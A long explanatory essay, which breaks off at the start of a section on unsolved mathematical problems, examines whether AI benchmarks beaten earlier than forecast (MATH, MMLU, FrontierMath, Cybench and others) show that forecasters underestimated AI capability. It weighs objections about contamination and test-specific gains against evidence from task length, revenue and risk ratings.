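# Whether benchmarks beaten early show that forecasters underestimated AI capability

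## Forecasts, test scores and capability

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Many benchmarks resemble school exams. MATH, for example, consists of problems from contests for the best American high-school students, and a system's score is the percentage it answers correctly. When MATH came out in January 2021, the best system scored about 7%. The test's creators thought substantial progress would take new algorithms because accuracy rose so slowly with model size, according to a 2023 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Forecasters in a prize contest expected the best score to be about 13% by June 2022, but it was 50%.

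Since then, AI systems have also beaten other benchmarks earlier than forecast, and many observers conclude that forecasters underestimate AI. Critics answer that the scores overstate what the systems can do. If so, a forecaster could have predicted too low a score and still have judged the systems' capability correctly.

### Asking about a future score

Suppose the best AI system scores 20% on a maths test of 200 problems. Forecasters estimate the best score any system will reach within two years, and their median estimate is 50%. Two years later, the best score is 80%.

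*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a repeated survey of 339 experts, along with members of the public and superforecasters (people with a top record in earlier tournaments on mostly geopolitical questions). One question concerns FrontierMath, a benchmark of original problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. Panellists saw the best score so far, 19%, and forecast the highest score at three later dates. For each date they gave a median, which the result should be equally likely to fall above or below, and a 25th and a 75th percentile. For the end of 2027, the typical expert gave a median of 55%, a 25th percentile of 38% and a 75th percentile of 70%. A well-calibrated forecaster expects the result to fall outside that range half the time, so such a result would not be very surprising. Whether 80% on the invented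 test counts as a bad miss likewise depends on how wide a range the forecasters put around their 50%.

A forecasting question is resolved, or settled, by a stated rule and date. For FrontierMath, the rule uses the score reported by Epoch AI, the research group that built the benchmark. If Epoch AI changes the problems, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, will try to have models tested on the original set. The institute may also adjust or disqualify a score if there is evidence of contamination, meaning that test questions, answers or close copies were in a model's training data. The provision for changed problems was prudent, because Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a revised collection of 338 problems.

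Forecasters then lose points according to how far their forecasts are from the result. A median forecast loses the same number of points whether it is too high or too low by a given amount. A 75th-percentile forecast loses three times as many points for being too low as for being too high by the same amount. Under such a rule, forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. But they are reporting beliefs about the test score, as the fine print defines it, and the rule doesn't reward them for being right about capability.

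The rules for resolving a forecasting question can greatly affect both which results count and what forecasters predict. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) counted the highest credibly claimed accuracy on MATH by 30 June 2023, which was 69.6%. A reader pointed to a result of 84.3%, published soon afterwards, from a version of GPT-4 that could run its own programs. Another participant replied that the rules excluded calculators, because a short script can solve many contest problems by trying a thousand candidate answers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland put only 2% on AI helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2027, but 40% by 2030. The 2% did not reflect a low opinion of AI, because the prize's sponsor waits at least two years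 after publication before it recognises a solution.

The date of a forecast matters too. In *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, Barnett (2021) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus to predict the score at the start of 2025. The community's final forecast was 95%, and the result was 94.8%. The question stayed open until the day it resolved, so the match is not evidence that forecasters in 2021 foresaw the result.

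### Score, capability and real-world impact

The 80% score on the invented test measures how well the system did on those 200 problems. Capability is what a system can do across all the tasks those problems represent, including tasks not on the test. Suppose a mathematician writes 200 new problems of the same kind and difficulty, and the system solves 130, or 65%. The other 15 points are test-specific gain, a rise in the score that does not carry over to similar tasks outside the test. Real-world impact is the effect of AI on work, output or events. It depends on adoption as well as capability, so a system that solves every new problem will have little impact if no engineer or teacher uses it.

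Even specialists find it hard to infer capability from a benchmark score. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post from early 2025, reports that Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, expected OpenAI's o3 model to win an easy gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad after OpenAI announced that it had scored 25% on FrontierMath. When the smaller o3-mini came out with a score of 20%, the post's author concluded that they had both read too much into o3's score. But AI systems did reach gold-medal level soon afterwards, in July 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

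Capability and impact can also grow at different speeds. Mayland compares AI to a battery that charges quickly and discharges into the world more slowly. Sometimes the impact is quick too. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging the use of AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. That share depends on mathematicians' habits and willingness to disclose, as well as on what the systems can do.

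### The inference from scores to capability

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, and the title gives the verdict. FrontierMath is among the main exhibits. The median LEAP expert expected a score of 75% by the end of 2030, and AI reached 94% by September 2026. Applied to the invented test, the reasoning runs:

1. The score rose faster than forecast: forecasters expected 50% and the result was 80%.
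2. The score tracks capability, so a rise on the test comes with a matching rise on similar tasks outside it.
3. Therefore capability rose faster than forecasters believed it would.

The conclusion also depends on the rarely stated assumption that the forecast of 50% expressed a belief about capability. That assumption may be false. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that someone who thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to progress towards human-level AI can forecast high scores and still expect human-level AI to be decades away. It names Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, as someone whose timelines are longer than others' largely for this reason.

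People make the same inference from scores to capability when forecasts prove accurate. Forecasters in a survey about 2025 were roughly right on benchmark scores, and their median date for human-level machine intelligence was 2030. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says this would "naively" suggest the world is on track for 2030. The caution is fair, because an accurate score forecast supports a belief about capability only to the extent that the score itself is evidence of capability.

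### The objection and two replies

Critics of the inference mostly attack the premise that the score tracks capability. They do so on three grounds.

One is contamination, where a system that met the problems in training can recall answers it could not have worked out. In the invented test, if the system could solve half of such problems, as the forecasters expected, but 40 of the 200 had leaked, it would score 60% by answering all of the leaked problems and half of the rest correctly. To reach 80%, it would need to have seen 120 of them. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath and, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, had the problems and solutions apart from 50 held-out questions. That access gave OpenAI the opportunity to train on them but does not show that it did.

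Narrow test design can inflate a score even without a leak. A test marked by software needs tasks with short, checkable answers, and systems may become good at those while remaining poor at the wider skill. The test would then have low construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Epoch AI notes that models can sometimes guess a FrontierMath answer from an informal argument, without doing the full mathematical work. It also notes that the tasks in RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, are tidy and give quick feedback, while real research involves millions of lines of code.

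Critics' last reason for doubting that benchmarks beaten early show underestimated capability is that benchmark gains may transfer weakly to real work. An early review of forecasts published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated it on other measures, including computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. This pattern is consistent with AI improving quickly on well-defined tests while its real-world impact lags. The review's author doubted that interpretation, partly because it was unclear what some of the other measures had to do with AI progress. Impact can also lag because offices are slow to adopt a capable system, in which case forecasters will still have underestimated capability. Lagging impact therefore supports the critics only where people try the system on real work and it fails.

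Defenders of the inference have two main replies, both based on evidence other than exam scores. The evaluation group METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model can complete at a stated success rate. Most forecasters expected the horizon at 80% success to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but Todd reports that it did so in April. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* describes a mid-January forecast for the horizon at 50% success that already looked too low by early March. Gains in time horizon are harder to dismiss as exam technique than gains in test scores, although the horizon is also estimated from a chosen set of tasks.

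The other reply is evidence from use. According to Todd's figures, AI assisted 5.7% of work at the end of 2025, more than the 4% most forecasters had expected. AI companies' revenue has also exceeded forecasts, and people seldom keep paying for a system that only does well on tests. Still, Todd agrees with most forecasters that large effects on GDP and employment have yet to appear, and revenue depends on price and marketing as well as capability.

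### Four causes of a missed forecast

When forecasters say 50% and the result is 80%, at least four different mistakes could lie behind it, alone or together.

- They misjudged capability. One mathematician on the LEAP panel was "deeply skeptical of LLMs ever being able to excel at complex math" (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots). Todd admits to having expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights.
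- They failed to foresee test-specific gain. Training aimed at a subject does not settle whether this happened. Steinhardt found that the 2023 record on MATH came from a model given extra training on mathematics, while the record on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, came from GPT-4 without any such training. Extra training in mathematics may well produce a better mathematician. It becomes test-specific gain only when the improvement stops at the edge of the test.
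- They extrapolated the scale badly. Forecasters can be right about how much better the next systems will be and wrong about how many percentage points that is worth. Todd had not fully appreciated that, on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%. LEAP panellists also disagreed about whether FrontierMath scores were entering the steep part of an S-shaped curve or leaving it.
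- They misjudged developers' effort. In a 2022 tournament both experts and superforecasters expected the costliest training run of 2030 to cost about $100–180 million. Planned Obsolescence thought in 2023 that one would probably pass $1 billion by 2025. Incentives to report results matter as well. On Cybench, a cybersecurity test, the median forecast for 2025 was 62% and the result was 82%. Epoch AI suggests that part of the reason was an exaggerated idea of how reluctant companies would be to publish high scores.

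If forecasters missed because they misjudged capability, a benchmark beaten early is direct evidence that they underestimated it. The same is usually true if they misjudged developers' effort, since a system that is better because its developer spent more is still better, although the forecasters may have been right about what each dollar would buy. If they missed because the gains were specific to the test or because they misread its scale, the early result is little evidence either way about whether they underrated the systems.

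### What the objection must prove

Forecasters may have underestimated AI capability even if scores are inflated. As a simplification, a score is the sum of capability, meaning the percentage of new problems of the same kind that the system would solve, and test-specific gain, which is the rest of the score. Real scores do not divide this neatly, but the simplification shows what the critics need to establish. In each row below, the forecast was 50% and the result was 80%.

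| Forecasters expected | What happened | Error about capability |
|---|---|---|
| capability 50, gain 0 | capability 80, gain 0 | 30 points too low |
| capability 50, gain 0 | capability 65, gain 15 | 15 points too low |
| capability 50, gain 0 | capability 50, gain 30 | none |
| capability 40, gain 10 | capability 50, gain 30 | 10 points too low |

In the second row, the critics are right that the score is inflated, but the forecasters still underestimated the system. The forecasters were right about its capability only if inflation they did not foresee accounts for the whole 30-point miss.

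The last row concerns forecasters who say they distrusted benchmarks all along. Someone who expects inflated scores should forecast higher scores. A sceptic who thought the systems would really solve half the problems, and that test-specific gain would add 20 points, should have answered 70%. A sceptic who expected the same gain but answered 50% must have thought the systems would really solve only 30%, so their error about capability is larger than their forecast suggests. In the survey about 2025, several forecasters raised their forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, because they expected companies to tune their models for it. The median forecast was 88%, higher than the result of 80.9%.

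Sceptics have a partial excuse for a low forecast if the question has a rule against contamination, as LEAP's does. They could expect benchmark problems to leak into training data and still forecast low, trusting the organisers to disqualify a contaminated score. This excuse does not cover narrow training, which the FrontierMath rules do not exclude.

The objection therefore needs evidence of what forecasters believed about capability at the time, from their written reasons or from their forecasts of other outcomes. Some of this evidence exists for FrontierMath. Murphy and colleagues sort the panellists' reasons under six themes: recent progress, the trend in scores, computing power at the time of answering, training data, whether current designs are suitable, and companies' incentives. None of these themes is distrust of the scores. Panellists with low forecasts doubted that current designs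 could do advanced mathematics, or that companies cared enough to make them do it.

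## How far forecasts of benchmark scores missed

### The Hypermind contest

The record of scored forecasts begins in August 2021, when the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. About 60 to 70 participants forecast the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks, MMLU and MATH, test language models. Steinhardt's group had released MATH earlier that year. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise what is happening in short videos. The fourth, an adversarial version of CIFAR-10, tests how robustly a system sorts small photographs into ten classes when an attacker has slightly changed each one to fool it.

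| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 points too low |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 points too low |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 points too low |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 points too high |

The forecasters also gave 90% credible intervals, ranges they thought had a 90% chance of containing the result. The results on the two language tests, MATH and MMLU, fell outside these ranges, while the two vision results fell inside. On robustness, the forecasters expected slightly more progress than occurred.

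The top score on MATH rose 43 points in the first year, to 50.3%, a level forecasters hadn't expected until 2025. They had expected a rise of about 6 points. But the size of the miss depended heavily on the publication date. Google published the result, from a model called Minerva, on 30 June 2022, the last day that counted. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the same forecast would have been about 6 points too high. The forecast for 2023 would still have been far too low, because forecasters had originally predicted 21%.

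Low effort and a restrictive interface don't seem to fully explain the miss. The prizes averaged about $20 per person per question, which may have discouraged effort, and Hypermind's interface limited how wide a range contestants could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and an interest in AI, about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score for 2026, with no limit on the width of their range. Minerva's score in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who had entered the contest, also thought the result would very probably have exceeded the 95th percentile of his forecast even with a better interface.

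In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023, and they did well. The result on MATH, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the result on MMLU, 86.4%, fell at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd made similar forecasts on the same date and did slightly better. Hypermind's contestants did well on MATH but again missed badly on MMLU. Their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, though Steinhardt estimated that combining the strengths of two models already published at the time would have given 74.2%.

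In Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, the community's median forecast was 76.3% and its 25th percentile was 70.7%, so progress in the year after Minerva was slower than most of the crowd expected. The median in Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset*, its question on MMLU, was 86.6%, almost exactly right. This is weak evidence of foresight, because the middle half of the forecast ran only from 85.6% to 87.9%, which suggests that forecasters had already seen GPT-4's score.

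Steinhardt had also published his reasons, so he could check them against events. On MMLU he had expected general improvements in language models to matter most, and they did. On MATH the record rose by about 18 points after his forecast. He guessed that GPT-4's larger size, better training and additional data added 11 points. He thought another 8 came from teaching the model to write solutions step by step, using worked answers to MATH's own practice problems, and that less specialised training data lowered the score by 1. If that breakdown is roughly right, most of the rise came from a better general model, and any gain specific to the test is most likely among the 8 points.

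### Superforecasters and experts in 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) recruited superforecasters and specialists, whereas Steinhardt's contest was open to anyone who signed up. The XPT put participants in teams and rewarded them for persuading one another as well as for accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, and scores the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Four of those questions concerned AI benchmarks or contests, including QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long texts. The table gives the paper's figures for the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome.

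| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters gave these outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. The Olympiad result surprised both groups most. It was not a fluke, because although every system failed the hardest problem in 2025, Planned Obsolescence reports that several achieved a perfect score in July 2026.

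Some of the gap between superforecasters and experts may be due to who knew about Minerva's recent score on MATH. In the first round of the tournament, around July 2022, the superforecasters put the 95th percentile of their forecast for MATH in 2024 at 55%, only about 5 points above the 50.3% Minerva had just scored. Steinhardt thought they had missed Minerva's result, possibly for lack of time, and that the experts may have done better simply because they knew about it. The superforecasters raised their forecasts later in the tournament. The experts finished with a median of 80%.

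Superforecasters and experts both expected far more from climate technology than it delivered, so neither group was pessimistic about technology in general. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, so the superforecasters' lower accuracy on AI doesn't reflect a general lack of skill.

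### Forecasts for the end of 2025

A younger group with more interest in AI made much better forecasts. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. AI Digest, the survey's publisher, recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Nearly three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. The respondents already expected rapid progress, and three-quarters of them saw more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly.

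The survey covered five benchmarks. The only new one here is OSWorld, which consists of simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the starting code and 1 matches human experts. The last column gives the share of respondents' 80% ranges that contained the result, which should be about 80% if the respondents were well calibrated.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
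|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |

As a group, these forecasters did not badly underestimate benchmark progress. Even on Cybench, 70% of their ranges contained the result. But only about 130 to 150 people gave a usable range for each test. The OSWorld figure may also predate a correction that raised the result from 66.3% to 72.6%.

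Some of the close forecasts look less accurate when compared with the year's progress. The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was only 7 points too high, but forecasters expected a rise of 16 points and the actual rise was 9, so they overestimated progress by more than three-quarters. The RE-Bench result came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI thinks other leading models might have scored higher if anyone had tested them, in which case the forecast was too low.

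FrontierMath is the most instructive of the five because its near-perfect overall median came partly from errors that offset each other. People who answered before OpenAI announced o3, when the record was 2%, gave a median about 30% below the eventual result, while those who answered afterwards gave one about 10% too high. The starting score and the result also came from different tests. The starting score of about 24% came from OpenAI's internal testing, but Epoch AI's testing decided the result, and o3's best score there was only about 18.7%. The record in Epoch AI's testing rose by 22 points during the year, so someone who started from 24% and added 16 points would have reached the right answer despite underestimating the rise.

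### FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro

LEAP's panel began forecasting later in 2025 and did worse on the same benchmark. Todd, who joined the panel that August, forecast that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. The record reached 40% by the end of 2025. By September 2026 it had reached 94%, far above the typical expert's 75th percentile for the end of 2027.

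Forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, were also far too low. Todd forecast a score of 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast among experts, superforecasters and the public. AI reached 53% by the end of 2025.

The experts did worse than newsletter readers, which is odd because the readers had forecast the same benchmark months earlier. One likely reason is the kind of people who answer a survey about rapid AI progress. The starting score may also have mattered, because LEAP showed its panellists 19%, while most of the earlier respondents saw 24%. Anyone who forecasts by multiplying the current score will get a lower forecast from 19%.

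Todd attributes the misses to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster AI progress that began in 2024 would last. Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old and new rates, and the faster pace continued. Todd also misjudged how gains appear on a percentage scale, which made the misses larger. Todd had corrected both errors by the end of 2025 and forecast more accurately after that.

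Todd scored five formal forecasts, and only the two on benchmarks missed their stated ranges. Those on task length, AI use at work and company revenue stayed within theirs, as far as anyone could tell in October 2026. Critics would expect this pattern if test scores were rising faster than everything else. But five forecasts by one person are weak evidence for that conclusion, and test scores may be harder to predict because they can rise sharply once systems can handle the difficulty of most of the questions.

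### What the forecasters believed

In their written reasons, forecasters doubted what AI could do, but they also paid little attention to recent trends and guessed that developers wouldn't bother with a test.

Doubt about AI capability is clearest for MATH. Steinhardt wrote in August 2021 that he had expected the problems to be hard for AI in the near future, and that a system solving 80% of them would impress him greatly. At least one person told his group that the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. Neither remark expresses distrust of the test. These weren't the contestants' own reasons, and Steinhardt was more doubtful than the contestants, whose high forecasts surprised him.

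Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* collects the reasons XPT teams gave for their forecasts about advanced AI. The median superforecaster expected a system by 2060 that could pass a demanding two-hour Turing test, answer expert questions, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn an old Atari game. The median expert expected one by 2046. Teams that favoured late dates argued that larger models would stop improving without new breakthroughs, and that skill at separate tasks would be hard to combine in one system. One team cited driverless cars, where the first 90% of the problem had taken about 10% of the work.

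One team came close to the critics' position when it wrote that AI in particular domains had advanced much faster than many experts predicted, but that this progress was not the same as general AI. Yet superforecasters as a group also gave low probabilities to the results on narrow tests, so their scepticism about general AI doesn't excuse their forecasts for MATH. However, the teams wrote these reasons for different questions, and individual members may have been more consistent than the group.

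The survey about 2025 gives more direct evidence that score forecasts reflected wider beliefs about AI. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, including on FrontierMath, than people who expected it later. If the second group had mainly doubted that benchmarks meant anything, they could have forecast scores just as high. Epoch AI found that the second group's forecasts were slightly more accurate across the five tests, but the difference was well within what chance could produce.

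Forecasters also differed over how much weight to give recent trends. Hadshar quotes a team whose members disagreed because some projected from the impressive models of the previous year or two, while others pointed to about 75 years of optimistic predictions about AI. One superforecaster in the tournament recalled that many others saw the recent progress as the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. That history supported caution, but a record of exaggerated promises is weak evidence about the next score on a benchmark where scores are already rising.

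The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual XPT participants failed to beat a formula that extended past trends. This was partly because many of the 38 questions concerned slow-moving quantities, so the finding can't be applied to AI benchmarks. On MATH in 2021 there was hardly a trend to extend, and a formula would have failed to predict Minerva's score, just as the forecasters did. Extending the trend after a jump can make forecasts too high. The Metaculus crowd overestimated scores on MATH after Minerva, and some forecasters overestimated scores on FrontierMath after o3. One of them, who wrote Epoch AI's review, had expected in May 2025 that the FrontierMath score would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year.

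A few dozen respondents explained their Cybench forecasts, and they gave two main kinds of reason for low ones. Some said the test was hard, but didn't explain how they got from that to a number and didn't extend the existing trend. Others expected companies to keep quiet about high scores for fear of scrutiny, and may have judged the systems' capability correctly. These explanations don't show how much each mistake contributed to the 20-point miss.

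Some forecasters in the XPT also doubted whether researchers would put effort into a test. One team wondered whether researchers would still care about the Atari game by the time a system could master it. Forecasters raised their forecasts when they expected developers to aim at a test. Many of those who forecast 1.2 or more on RE-Bench thought that companies would optimise heavily for such tasks, and others had argued the same about SWE-bench Verified.

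Hardly any respondents explained a low forecast by saying that the test would measure the wrong thing. But the written reasons are a poor sample, because most respondents gave none and those with the lowest forecasts explained the least. On RE-Bench, for example, people who forecast less than 0.9 offered little explanation, and one called the figure a naive guess. Some of them may have had considered reasons to distrust benchmarks that they didn't write down.

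### Correlated questions and the choice of tests

Nearly all the large misses in these contests were underestimates. When a group's median forecast was too high, it was off by no more than about 7 points. Forecasters underestimated scores by 20 points on Cybench and by 38 on MATH in 2022, and the typical LEAP expert's median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2027 is already 39 points too low. There are fewer independent observations here than questions, which weakens what looks like a strong case for systematic underestimation.

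If the four AI outcomes in the XPT had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' a chance of about 1 in 500. They were not independent, because a better language model tends to do better on reading, exams and mathematics. At the other extreme, if Olympiad gold, the least likely outcome, always came with the other three, the chance of all four would equal the chance of gold, which was 1 in 43 for superforecasters and 1 in 12 for experts. The implied chance for each group lies somewhere between these extremes, and if the experts' was close to 1 in 12, bad luck could plausibly explain their miss.

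Scores on the five tests in the 2025 survey also rise and fall together across models, and Epoch AI suggests that they may partly reflect a single underlying ability. A handful of advances, such as Minerva, GPT-4 and the reasoning models that followed o3, could account for most of the surprises since 2021. Forecasters who did not foresee these advances made a few mistakes that showed up on many tests.

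The results also depend on which benchmarks are chosen. Organisers tend to ask about benchmarks that researchers are discussing and that still have room for improvement, and developers are likely to be working hard in those areas. Steinhardt's contest included a robustness test that was less tied to competition over language models, and it was the only one of the four on which progress fell short of the forecasts. AI Digest chose its benchmarks for their relevance to automating AI research, so four of the five involve coding or using a computer. Other selections have suggested that forecasters overestimate progress. One XPT team, quoted by Hadshar, cited an argument that Metaculus's technology forecasts leaned towards optimism.

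Timing also biases the count of missed forecasts. If a forecast for the best score by the end of 2027 is too low, that becomes clear as soon as a system beats it, but nobody can show that it was too high until the date arrives. A review written in October 2026 can therefore find only underestimates among forecasts for later dates. This bias can't account for the results on FrontierMath or LiveCodeBench Pro, where the record passed the forecasts by a wide margin months before they came due. But a count of benchmarks beaten early leaves out any slower tests on which the same forecasters may yet prove too optimistic.

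## How forecasts of other outcomes fared

If forecasters underestimated AI capability, they should also have underestimated what AI would do outside tests, but not if their benchmark forecasts were too low only because the scores were inflated. The best evidence comes from people who forecast both kinds of outcome, because they presumably based both sets of forecasts on the same beliefs about AI.

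### The Metaculus tournament

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Metaculus, with prize money for the forecasters. They answered 111 questions, some due in six months and others in more than six years. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 that had clearly resolved by June 2023. The questions fell into four categories:

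- scores on machine-learning benchmarks
- computing power, such as the performance per dollar of the best graphics chips, or the total power of the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers
- the number of new papers in particular branches of machine learning
- economic indicators, such as the market value of certain technology companies

Each Metaculus forecast was a probability distribution, so Prieto could calculate the percentile at which each result fell. Prieto reversed the scale on questions where a lower number meant faster progress, so a high percentile always meant that AI had moved faster than expected. If forecasts are unbiased and well calibrated, the results should be spread evenly across the percentiles over many questions.

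Prieto found no significant bias across all 69 questions using a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between the observed spread of outcomes and an even one. But this overall result hid opposite errors, with forecasts too low for benchmarks and too high for computing power and the number of papers. Forecasts of the economic indicators were slightly too high, but this could easily have been due to chance.

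Prieto found that the 95% confidence interval for the average percentile on benchmark questions did not overlap with the intervals for computing power or papers, and overlapped with the one for economic indicators by only 2 percentage points. In a regression, each of the other three categories was also significantly below benchmarks, with p-values under 0.01. These results are less decisive than they look, because the categories averaged only about 17 questions each, and questions about the same chips or the same branch of research are not independent.

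Prieto had several reasons to doubt that this contrast supports the critics. Most TOP500 machines run numerical simulations and have little to do with AI, and some of the fastest had no graphics chips at all. The number of papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field. Most of the forecasts also came due before or shortly after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so better systems had little time to affect anything else.

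Even perfect counts of chips and papers would measure only what goes into AI research, so a forecaster could overestimate the number of papers and still underestimate what AI systems can do. Chip prices also depend on many things other than AI. They jumped during the tournament, probably because of supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners. The tournament therefore shows that forecasters were not pessimistic about everything related to AI, but it is a poor test of what they thought AI could do.

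### Public concern and revenue

An outcome is a worse measure of AI capability if a change of mind among customers, investors or voters could shift it while AI stayed equally capable. Public concern about AI is one such outcome. Revenue is another, although customers' decisions depend partly on whether the product works.

The survey about 2025 that Epoch AI reviewed asked about both, and the same respondents had forecast benchmark scores.

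| Outcome at the end of 2025 | Value shown to forecasters | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technological advances as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Some people who forecast more than 5% on the second question expected job losses and safety worries to alarm the public. They overestimated attention to AI, and that error is hardly evidence about AI's capability.

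The revenue forecasts were far too low. Only 58% of respondents' 80% ranges contained the result, a worse record than on any of the five benchmarks. Part of the error came from the starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, while the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents seem to have assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year. Tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, but revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold, so the outdated figure explains only a small part of the miss. Some respondents may have confused annualised revenue with the total for the year, but only two of the 33 who gave reasons clearly did so.

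These respondents were roughly right about benchmarks but underestimated revenue by almost half. If AI were improving on tests without becoming more useful, the errors should have gone the other way. Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports the writer Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models grow more impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect human-level AI soon, but more useful at the rate predicted by people who expect it late. It considers revenue a possible exception.

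Superforecasters have since also underestimated AI companies' revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd was more optimistic, and his median forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies at the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

Strong sales are good evidence that the systems are useful outside tests, but revenue also depends on price and marketing. The respondents who explained their revenue forecasts mostly extended past growth, so they may have misjudged how fast companies could sell AI rather than what it could do.

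### AI at work and in the economy

Forecasters came closer on AI use at work, predicting 4% for the end of 2025 when the result was 5.7%. Todd thinks a forecast of 12% by 2027 could still prove right. According to Murphy and colleagues, the typical LEAP expert expected AI to assist 18% of working hours in the United States by 2030, about four times the level at the time of the forecast. Use would have to grow by about 26% a year to rise from 5.7% to 18% by then.

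A modest underestimate of AI use is weak evidence that forecasters underestimated AI capability. The share of work that AI assists measures how often people use it, and may count a little help the same as a lot. That share can rise when an employer adds a chatbot to its office software, or fall when an employer bans one, even if the chatbot's abilities don't change.

Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. This does not show that the systems are weaker than their scores suggest, because anyone who expects slow adoption will also forecast a small economic effect. Todd forecast higher benchmark scores than most of the LEAP panel and still wrote that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while".

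### Risk ratings

Respondents to the survey about 2025 also predicted whether OpenAI would raise the official risk ratings of its models. It rated models as low, medium, high or critical in several areas, under a framework it published in 2023. These ratings are a more direct measure of capability than revenue is, because they are meant to describe what a model could help someone do, whether or not anyone does it.

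Respondents gave a 60% chance that the rating for cybersecurity would rise from low to medium, a 65% chance of a similar rise for autonomy, and a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high. All three rises happened. OpenAI dropped a fourth area, persuasion, before the question could resolve. If the three rises were independent, these forecasts would imply about a 12% chance of all of them happening. The ratings tend to rise together, which makes the joint chance higher, so the result is only a mild surprise.

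The reasons behind the 30% are more informative. Many respondents doubted that a model could help an expert devise a truly new threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But a model would also earn the high rating if it gave meaningful help to people with only basic training. Respondents underestimated how soon a model would do that, so they were wrong about what AI could do, at least by OpenAI's assessment.

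### Unsolved problems in mathematics

Open mathematical problems provide a much stronger check. Nobody can leak the answer to an unsolved problem, and a complete proof is unlikely to be a lucky guess. Forecasts of when AI would solve such problems are also direct forecasts of capability, which doesn't have to be inferred from a score or a sales figure.

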